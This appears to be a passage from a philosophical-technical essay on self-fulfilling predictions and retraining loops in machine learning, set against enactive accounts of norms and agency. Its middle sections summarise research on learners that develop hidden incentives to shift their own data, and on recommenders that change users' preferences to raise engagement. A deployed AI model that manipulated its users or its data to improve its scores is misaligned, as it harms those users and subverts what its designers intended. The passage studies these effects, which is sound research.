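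Three police captains use software that predicts where crime will be high, and its predictions are equally bad in all three precincts. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted areas. They record more crime there than they otherwise would have, so the predictions look good and the captain has no reason to doubt them. Captain Rotation changes which officers patrol the predicted areas but keeps the number the same. Crime there is no higher than elsewhere, and the captain begins to suspect the software. Captain Avoidance keeps officers away from the predicted areas to reduce their stress. Few officers are left to record crime there, so the predictions look wrong, and this captain also has a reason to investigate.

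King and Mertens trace the problem to what they call a process mistake, in which people treat something as independent of their actions when it is not. Checking predictions against outcomes is usually sensible, but here it makes matters worse. Captain Deployment may trust the software more after each apparent success. If analysts also train the next model on the skewed crime records, the mistake enters its predictions. In the hospital case, a prediction of death leads doctors to withdraw treatment. The patient's death then removes any chance of finding out that the prediction was wrong, yet the doctors may come to trust such predictions more.

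King and Mertens regard this as a special problem of self-fulfilling predictions, because self-defeating ones normally fail visibly. Captain Avoidance's month is an example of such a failure, but retraining can remove this difference between the two kinds of prediction. In the earlier example of negative feedback, the first prediction is 2 seconds too low. After several rounds, people watch for about as long as the model predicts, so the error signal disappears. Comparing data from a settled loop with cases in which nobody acts on the prediction could still reveal the prediction's influence, as King and Mertens note, but urgent practical decisions often leave no time for such a study.

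For enactive writers, a bacterium that swims away from sugar is failing if it will run out of energy as a result. This doesn't depend on comparing a prediction with an outcome. Barandiaran and Egbert measure their protocell's degree of failure by the extra food needed to save it. This kind of failure can also go undetected, but it still has consequences for the thing that fails.

A loop can have either problem without the other. In the example from Hashimoto and colleagues, where a service drives away half its audience, the measured average loss falls from 1 to nearly 0 while the pattern that had kept the second group on the service dies out. By contrast, the heavily penalized model that predicts 2.3 seconds while people watch for 7.7 is wrong in every round, and it can stay wrong for as long as the engineers keep the penalty.

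On the invented platform, the two standards conflict after the faulty update lowers the prediction from 8 seconds to 4.5. The error signal indicates that the prediction is still 1 second too high, but the video would stay prominent only if the prediction rose above 5. Retraining lowers the prediction further, which reduces the error and ends the promotion.

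## Does the loop regulate its own conditions?

The fourth test, self-regulation, corresponds to what Ezequiel Di Paolo calls adaptivity. Under his 2005 definition, a system close to its viability boundary must distinguish tendencies that carry it towards the boundary from those that carry it away, and respond to them differently. Its response must turn the dangerous tendencies into safe ones, or at least make them less dangerous.

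A system that regulates its own conditions does more than persist. A protocell with enough of chemical A recovers from a small loss, but it would react the same way if its food were about to run out. Barandiaran and Egbert therefore separate establishing a norm from following one. The protocell's chemistry establishes a norm because it determines how much food the cell needs. To study norm-following, they add a mechanism that moves the cell towards higher concentrations of food. The cell's behaviour follows the norm if the change it causes tends to match the normative field, which is the extra food that would make the cell viable again.

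Barrett objects that when enactive writers define norms explicitly, their norms only rule things out. That would be a serious gap in a theory of value, but the test here is only whether a retraining loop steers away from its limits.

### Retraining takes the data as given

On the invented platform that promotes videos with high predictions, where the boundary lies at 5 seconds, retraining raises a prediction of 5.5 seconds to 8 and lowers one of 4.5 to 2. In both cases it replaces the old prediction with the latest average. This keeps the video prominent in the first case but not in the second. Nothing in the procedure detects which side of the boundary the prediction is on. Each round fits a model to a fixed log and does not account for the data that the new model will produce.

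A contracting loop corrects every disturbance, whether harmless or dangerous, in the same way, but it has no viability boundary to avoid.

### The extra gradient term

Some learning methods do account for the data they are about to produce. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) argue that a learner must anticipate its effects to do well after deployment, because retraining leads at best to a stable point. They prove that the performative risk at a stable point can exceed the lowest possible performative risk by any amount.

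The difference between the two approaches comes from the product rule of calculus. Suppose that deploying a model with parameter θ produces an outcome z with probability density p(z; θ). The performative risk is the loss ℓ averaged over that density:

PR(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p(z; θ) dz.

The parameter appears in both factors, so the slope of the risk has two terms:

PR′(θ) = ∫ ℓ′(z; θ) p(z; θ) dz + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p′(z; θ) dz.

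A prime means the rate of change with θ. The first term gives the change in loss if the data stay the same, and retraining uses only this term. The second gives the change in loss caused by the shift in the data. It is negative if raising θ makes high-loss outcomes rarer.

A platform can estimate the first term from its log. The second is harder, because the latest log contains only data that the current model produced. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, estimate it by comparing successive deployments. They assume they know the general form of the distribution, such as a bell curve of fixed width, but not how its centre depends on the model. If θ rose by 0.1 between two deployments and the centre moved by 0.3, the centre moves about three units per unit of θ. The method takes a few ordinary gradient steps to collect such comparisons, then uses both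 terms in later steps. It needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, so in this form it would not work for a large neural network. The same researchers extend the approach to populations that take time to respond in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021).

Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, need to know only how deployment moves the data, not the form of the whole distribution. If deploying θ adds the same amount m(θ) to every outcome, the second term becomes

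m′(θ) × the average of ∂ℓ/∂z,

which is the rate at which the model moves the data, times the rate at which the loss changes as the data move.

### Steering onto the boundary

To apply this formula to the invented platform, let f be the prediction and w the average viewing time, and suppose that individual viewing times vary equally around w whatever the prediction. With squared error, the first term is 2(f − w). For predictions between 4 and 6 seconds, each extra second predicted adds three seconds to the average viewing time, so the second term is −3 × 2(f − w).

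At a prediction of 5.5, where people watch for 6.5 seconds, the first term is −2 and the second is +6. Retraining uses only the first term and raises the prediction. A learner that uses both lowers it, because viewing time falls by three seconds for each second taken off the prediction, and the two become equal at 5. From 4.5, the same learner raises the prediction to 5, so it settles on the boundary from either side.

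Adaptivity requires a system to turn a tendency towards the boundary into a tendency away from it. At 5.5, this learner does the reverse, since ordinary retraining would have carried the video to full promotion. At 4.5, it stops the fall, but only because the error happens to be zero at 5. If the engineers went back to ordinary retraining, even a slight deviation from 5 would send the prediction to 2 or 8.

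As with the biased coin, an anticipating learner may aim for a point that isn't stable, and retraining from there can even overshoot the stable point. In an example from Izzo and colleagues, the loss is z·θ, with θ between −1 and 1. Suppose the average outcome is θ + 0.5. The first term of the slope is then θ + 0.5 and the second is θ. The stable point is −0.5, where the first term is zero, and the optimal point is −0.25, where the two terms sum to zero. At −0.25 the average outcome is 0.25, so a learner that refitted its model there would move to −1, past the stable point. It can stay at the optimal point only by disregarding the best fit to its current data.

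Anticipating learners also have trouble finding that point. Miller and colleagues show that, under an additional condition on the distribution map, the performative risk is guaranteed to be convex only if the map's sensitivity is at most γ/(2β), half the limit below which retraining is guaranteed to converge. Without convexity, following the slope can lead to a point that is only locally best. For some kinds of distribution map, the risk is convex however strong the feedback is. Miller and colleagues propose estimating these maps and then minimizing the risk on the estimate.

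In their 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues compare the search for the optimal point to a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries slot machines with unknown payouts. Each deployment gives the platform a full set of data instead of a single payout, and the platform can use that data to score other models too.

### Performative power

A learner can steer only as far as people respond. *Performative Power* measures how far a firm could move a population with any action open to it:

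P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

Here z(u) is the data that person u currently produces, and z_f(u) is the data u would produce if the firm took action f. Whoever applies the measure chooses how to define the distance between the two. It could be the change in the minutes a viewer spends on radical videos, or in what a creator uploads.

This power limits the gain from anticipation. If the firm fits a model to its current data, its loss after deployment exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most 4LP, where L is again the loss's greatest rate of change with the data. A firm with little power can therefore ignore its own effects with little increase in its loss.

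Competition reduces a firm's power. In a simple model of two interchangeable services, where people always choose the one that offers them more, each firm's power is zero at equilibrium. In another model, many firms share a population equally, and each anticipates its own small effect. As the number of firms grows, their equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point of the distribution map that a monopoly would face. If they colluded, they would choose the monopoly's optimal point instead. A stable point in a real market therefore doesn't prove that the learners are short-sighted, since each may anticipate its effects but have too little influence to gain from doing so.

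Regulation requires this kind of power, just as a thermostat needs a heater. But the measure excludes the firm's objective by design, so its value is the same whether the firm uses its influence to keep its users or drive them away.

An accuracy objective can favour driving users away. Suppose the toy service, which dies if its active users fall below 20% of its potential users, currently has 80%. One in eight of these users is easy to predict, with a loss of 0.1, and the rest have a loss of 1, so the average is about 0.89. If an anticipating learner could make the difficult users leave, the average loss would fall to 0.1, but only 10% of the potential users would remain, and the service would dwindle until it had no data to learn from. An objective of maximizing total viewing time would favour keeping the users, but the learner would then be sustaining the service only as a means to viewing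 time, and would let it shrink if that ever produced more.

### Hidden incentives and the outer loop

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a learner might come to change its own data without being designed to. They call the incentive for a behaviour hidden if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance but training would not lead the learner to adopt it, however much capacity and experience the learner had.

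They built two simple tests. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so 0 is the best prediction for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other in the next round. So the learner can make its next task easier by accepting an extra squared error of about 0.25 now. In the second test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. Its training rewards only the present round, so it should defect.

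Ordinary training almost never exploited the delayed benefit in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They did not change the loss or the rewards. With large populations, the learners often behaved in ways that lowered their present accuracy or points but improved their own future conditions.

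The outer loop favors cooperation partly because it compares learners after several rounds, when the delayed benefit has arrived. But cooperation also appeared when selection happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is already collecting the reward when the outer loop compares scores. The same correlation can bias a learner with no outer loop toward cooperating. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs even though it was trained only on immediate reward.

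Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing users a type of article made them more interested in it, and their loyalty to the service rose or fell depending on how much the top article interested them. In 20 runs with population-based training, accuracy improved faster than in 20 without it. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed further. Some of this change occurred under ordinary training too, because the simulation had the feedback built in. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training increased the change only among those that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced it among less accurate ones.

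The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so the next learner to arrive gets the benefit of the previous learner's sacrifice. This brought behaviour in the simple tests close to normal, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time in one setting with a small population and selection after every round. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

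Companies have outer loops of their own, such as Yandex's live comparison of recommenders and Cursor's tests before each deployment. Even if each round of retraining doesn't account for its effects on people, the choice between versions could favour those whose effects improve their scores. This could happen only if a version's influence on its users lasted long enough to affect its own results.

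Whether such a learner would have a norm of its own depends on the theory of norms. Barandiaran and Egbert describe an evolutionary view, on which a behaviour has a function if natural selection favoured it. By analogy, if the outer loop copied a learner because it changed its data, changing its data could be a function of that learner. The organizational view, which they prefer, bases norms on what keeps the system going now. A learner in the outer loop lasts longer if it shifts its data successfully, so it comes closer to self-maintenance than plain retraining does. But it lasts because the outer loop copies accurate learners, and the engineers could change that rule without altering anything the learner does.

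### Recommenders that shift preferences

Recommenders increasingly optimize for engagement over long periods, which gives them a direct incentive to change what people like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting such changes before deployment. They train a model on records of what people were shown and what they chose. The model infers each person's changing preferences from these records and can simulate how those preferences would develop under a new recommender. The method assumes that the researchers know how preferences lead to choices.

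To decide which changes are worrying, they specify "safe shifts" that they trust. One candidate is how preferences would develop under random recommendations. They then take the items a person chose under the new recommender and compare how much the person values those items with how much the person would have valued them if their preferences had developed in the trusted way. A large difference suggests that the recommender has shifted people's preferences toward what it offers.

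In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove simulated users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. On the measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for leaving the safe region. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind occurs in practice.

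The penalized recommender comes closer to the form of adaptivity than any other learner described here. Its training predicts when a policy would leave a defined region and discourages that policy. But the designers chose the region, and it describes acceptable changes in people. A recommender could lose all its users while staying well inside the region, or be highly successful outside it.

### A causal test for agents

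*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test of agency that does not depend on self-maintenance. It defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse can go left or right along a track, and the cheese is usually on the right. If someone moves the cheese to the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse starts going left. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe became wider.

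A thermostat on its own fails the test because it would keep turning the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A trained policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

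By the rough definition, plain retraining seems to pass too. In the original watch-time example, if the feedback strength fell from 0.4 to 0.2, retraining would move the prediction from 20 seconds to 15. But the formal test also depends on whether the adaptation would stop if the action had no effects. If the platform stopped using the predictions to rank videos, the predictions would no longer influence viewing, but retraining would still adjust them whenever a video became more or less appealing. The adjustments would stop only if the predictions no longer affected their own score. The process therefore looks like an agent that aims at accuracy, and its influence on viewing is not part of that aim.

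Two biased coins show how retraining differs from a learner that anticipates its own influence. The first coin has a bias of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, and the second has a bias of 0.25 and no feedback. If the deployed model has θ = 0.25, both coins produce the same data, with 75% heads when X = +1. Retraining doesn't take the model's influence on the coin into account, so it leaves the model at 0.25 in both cases. A learner that knows the feedback strength does take it into account, and moves to 1/3 with the first coin while staying at 0.25 with the second.

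The enactive criterion is instead whether a system regulates itself by norms of its own. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. An enactive philosopher would treat this as a reason to deny that the goals are the agents' own.

A system can also meet the enactive requirement for norm-following and fail the causal test. A protocell that always moves towards higher concentrations of food meets the enactive requirement because, in normal surroundings, this movement helps it stay viable. It fails the causal test because, if someone changed its surroundings so that the movement led it away from food, it would keep moving in the same way until it died, much as the thermostat keeps switching on the rewired heater. The table applies both criteria, and its verdicts on retraining and on anticipating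 learners are inferences from the definitions.

| System | Adapts if its effects change? | Takes its effect on the data into account? | Acts to stay within its own limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model with fixed weights | No | No | No |
| Plain retraining | Yes, over several rounds | No | No |
| Learner that minimizes performative risk | Yes | Yes | Only where that lowers its loss |
| Protocell that moves towards food | No | Does not learn from data | Yes, in normal surroundings |
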